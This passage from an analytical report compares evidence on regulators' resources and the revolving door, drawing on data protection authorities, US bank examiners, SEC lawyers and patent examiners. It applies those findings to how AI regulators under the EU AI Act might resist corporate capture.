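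An overwhelming majority of interviewees said that the GDPR had greatly increased their workload. The law obliges an authority to handle every complaint, however petty, so many authorities put complaints before their other duties. Some interviewees said that their authority lacked the resources to investigate risky uses of data on its own initiative. Several found it hard to compete with private employers for people with the right legal and technical skills. In some countries, competitive public service recruitment attracted generalists whom the authority then had to train on the job. Lithuania's authority had earlier complained that its salaries were too low compared with private ones, according to an official overview by the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2022).

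Officials asked whether they have enough money have a reason to say no, and FRA did not check their answers against budgets or case counts. But their account of complaints is credible because it fits the record of Spain's AEPD, which starts few cases of its own.

### Budgets and decisions

If money were the main obstacle, authorities with larger budgets should produce more decisions. The combined budget of Europe's data protection authorities doubled between 2016 and 2022, to roughly €330 million. Ryan listed each authority's 2022 budget and the number of cross-border cases it had decided since 2018 after an investigation. The ratio of the two is a crude measure of output.

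| Country | Budget in 2022 (€ million) | Cross-border decisions | Decisions per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 7.9 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Sweden | 12.0 | 36 | 3.0 |
| France | 24.3 | 54 | 2.2 |
| Spain | 16.9 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Germany (all authorities) | 104.2 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Ireland | 23.0 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Netherlands | 28.3 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Italy | 44.6 | 1 | 0.02 |

The relationship between budget and output is weak. Italy had the second-largest budget in Europe and the lowest output in the table. But the measure understates Italy's work, because the country hosts the European headquarters of few large technology companies and its authority worked mostly on domestic cases. National law may also have kept some Dutch, German and Spanish decisions off the register. The measure is unreliable for the smallest authorities. Estonia decided 19 cases on a budget of €0.9 million, more than 20 per million,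 but this doesn't make it the strongest enforcer in Europe, since the register counts small and large cases alike.

The figures therefore support only the modest conclusion that a large budget does not guarantee many decisions. They cannot show what would happen if a government doubled a given authority's funding. FRA's interviews suggest that extra money might have little visible effect partly because complaints absorb it. Better evidence that resources matter comes from American bank supervision, where economists could compare two examiners of the same bank.

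### One bank, two examiners

An American bank with a state charter answers to its state's regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. To reduce paperwork, Congress provided in 1994 for the two to take turns examining the bank, with 12 or 18 months between examinations. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is known as CAMELS after the six things it covers, including capital, management and liquidity.

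*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) used this rotation to test whether the identity of the examiner affects a bank's rating. Comparing banks under different regulators would mix the regulator's effect with differences between the banks, because banks choose their charters. Countrywide, for example, moved to the OTS in search of lighter supervision.

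With the rotation, each bank serves as its own comparison. In simplified form,

R = β × F + bank effect + error

where R is the rating a bank receives at an examination and F is 1 if the examiner is federal and 0 if not. The bank effect removes everything permanent about the bank, such as its size or a cautious management. The error contains whatever changes between examinations, including the bank's real condition. β measures the effect of the examiner only if F is unrelated to that error, and the rotation makes this plausible because the schedule, not the bank's health, determines whose turn it is. A bank's condition may well worsen between a state examination and the next federal one, but it is just as likely to worsen between a federal examination and the next state one. Over thousands of examinations these changes cancel out, and a lasting difference must come from the examiners.

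The schedule depends partly on a bank's health, since a bank's size and condition help determine whether its examination cycle is 12 or 18 months. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the economists used examinations from 1996 to 2010 of banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better. Amit Seru, one of the economists, said the results also held when they added the weaker banks.

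Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for the rating of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision, and some began to tidy their books as a federal examination approached.

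Agarwal and colleagues tested whether stricter examiners were also better ones by looking at what happened later. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. This part of the argument is weaker because the rotation does not assign banks to states, and a state with a struggling economy might have both lenient examiners and failing banks. However, individual banks were also more likely to fail when the gap between their state and federal ratings was larger.

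The economists found that local unemployment explained more of the state examiners' leniency than any other factor, which suggests state officials worried that a crackdown would hurt local borrowers and jobs. States with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient, which is some of the best available evidence that resources affect how strictly an agency applies its rules. The economists found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Banks did consider the gap between state and federal examiners when deciding which states to enter, and Marcelin fears that companies will treat AI sandboxes the same way.

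### SEC lawyers who left for law firms

Economists have two hypotheses about how regulators behave when they expect to work in the industry. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, they are lenient to win favor with firms. Under the human capital hypothesis, they enforce the rules vigorously to show expertise that private employers will pay for.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both on the SEC. They took 284 civil cases over false accounting that the agency filed between 1990 and 2007 and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other employers and the remaining 103 had joined private law firms. The economists judged how hard each lawyer had pushed by the money the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the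 SEC charged the chief executive personally. They did not use victories in court because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms collected more money than their colleagues, but their other results were much the same. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on a measure of how much a firm specialised in this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. If career plans influenced how these lawyers enforced the law, they appear to have made them tougher.

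The most able lawyers may have both won bigger cases and received better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving, and the results did not change. They also found some signs of rent seeking. Lawyers bound for specialist firms obtained weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff.

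The larger limitation is that the sample contains only cases the SEC filed. If a lawyer dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer, the sample would not include it. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before any lawsuit. The economists acknowledged the gap and tried to address it by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could not easily have dropped. They found no sign of leniency in those cases. The economists were also unable to study the SEC's leaders.

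Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive and raised a different risk of capture. According to the summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), division heads who come and go through the revolving door may expose the agency to cultural biases. Such a bias would be hard to measure because it would affect the whole division, leaving no unaffected colleagues for comparison.

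### Patent examiners and their future employers

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides much better data. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over one million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

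Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower figure, about 8.5 percentage points, comes from the most demanding comparison, which accounts for how generous each examiner is and how successful each firm is overall. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in a specialised unit, so examiners could not pick out the easy applications from a favoured firm.

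Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests of whether examiners approved applications to win favour with future employers or simply because they admired those firms. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which makes sense if they were keeping their options open in a city where they wanted to live. They were more generous to firms near their old university too, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners had granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other inventors, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

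The economists stressed that none of this requires an explicit deal, and that the revolving door may still make examiners work harder overall. They also warned against concluding that the government should restrict where examiners can work, because a ban might discourage talented people from joining.

### Why both findings can be true

The SEC study compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, across all their defendants, while the patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms. A lawyer who obtains 28% more than colleagues from most defendants but 10% less than colleagues from clients of one law firm would look tough in the first comparison and lenient in the second, as long as that firm's clients are a small part of the lawyer's work.

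SEC lawyers and patent examiners also face different incentives. Law firms that defend clients against the SEC sell knowledge of how the agency builds a case, and an SEC lawyer demonstrates that knowledge by building strong cases. Patent firms sell granted patents, and examiners can easily please them by approving their applications, because supervisors mostly accept junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny. The firm also knows which examiner handled an application, since the cover page of each letter from the office names both. An SEC lawyer works in a team on a public lawsuit before a judge, so a favour is harder to grant and easier to notice.

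Credit rating agencies may show both effects. According to research that deHaan and colleagues cite, analysts who left to join a company they had rated tended to be tough raters until their last year at the agency. Career prospects can therefore encourage diligence for years and then, when a particular job is in view, leniency towards that employer.

### Influence on AI policy

Nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI regulators, because they have decided too few cases. Researchers have instead examined how companies influence the people who write the rules.

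In January and February 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, 13 of them with people in the United States. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. The most common answers were:

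| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, mainly withholding information | 9 |
| Deference to executives' status and expertise | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They mainly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that concerned Stigler. Two thought the revolving door was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to enforce. One predicted it could reach the scale seen in the defence sector.

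These counts record how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much effect it had, and the researchers chose the interviewees partly for convenience. They cite firmer figures on the amount of lobbying. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and one expert said that companies accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission registered that year. These meetings are evidence of access, but Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether they changed anything.

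Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and applied it to 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and companies' evasion or contested interpretation of existing laws. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but the total is weak evidence of how widespread capture is, since journalists covering a summit are likely to report on lobbying. The total also includes executives arguing publicly against a rule, whether or not they persuaded any official.

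The most careful measurement comes from Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026). In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they tested Wagner's idea of information capture on 2,664 public comments that American agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract every source cited in the comments, checked the results by hand, and compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

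Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64% of their citations to their own research were to papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal legal argument to the associations that represent them.

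Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They did not measure whether agencies followed the advice in the comments, and they cite earlier research finding that businesses influence final rules more than others do. Their result fits the interviews, in which nine experts mentioned companies controlling what officials know and only one mentioned information overload. In AI, companies appear to gain more by withholding information than by supplying too much.

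### Which results apply to AI agencies

The findings on recruitment apply most directly. Privacy regulators struggled to hire technologists when competing with ordinary software companies, and an AI agency competes with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Complaints will probably go mainly to national agencies, because anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. AESIA could therefore end up like the AEPD, with most of its staff handling complaints, unless it reserves some of them for its own investigations.

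Whether AI officials resemble SEC lawyers or patent examiners probably depends on their job. A Commission lawyer who drafts a decision against OpenAI builds a public reputation that law firms in Brussels would value, so the SEC result is the better guide. An engineer who evaluates models is closer to the patent examiner. The most likely private employers are the few companies whose models the engineer tests, those companies know the engineer by name, and much of the work never becomes public. Tabakovic and Wollmann found the most favouritism in years of heavy hiring, and AI companies are hiring heavily. But evaluators work in teams and the Commission takes the final decision, so one engineer has less power than a patent examiner whose supervisor barely checks the work. The engineer's remaining discretion is in early choices, such as whether to pursue an odd test result, which the SEC study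 could not observe.

A long ban on staff later joining AI companies would make hiring harder for an agency that already struggles to recruit. Assigning evaluators to companies by lot, having a second team repeat some of the tests, and requiring staff to disclose talks about future jobs would be less burdensome. Random assignment would also let researchers check later whether evaluators had favoured their future employers. The evidence on people who move from industry to a regulator is mildly reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. However, their sample was small, and a law firm differs from a company under supervision.

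The bank study suggests that national authorities will be more lenient than Brussels with companies that matter to their local economy, which supports the decision to give the AI Office more of the supervision. But the AI Office is not neutral toward European companies. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and co-founder of the French developer Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements of the AI Act. If the AI Office behaves like the state bank examiners, it will be most tempted to be lenient with Mistral. Its first cases, however, concern American companies, and the pressure in those cases comes from Washington.

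Studies of AI policy cover enforcement least, since they examine the period when governments were writing the rules. Companies can still influence what a rule means after it becomes law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on codes and technical standards that industry helps to write, and that providers keep considerable discretion in interpreting their duties. An agency with its own test results can better challenge those interpretations. The AI Office can also formally request information that companies would rather withhold, whereas the officials who drafted the rules usually had to rely on what companies chose to share.
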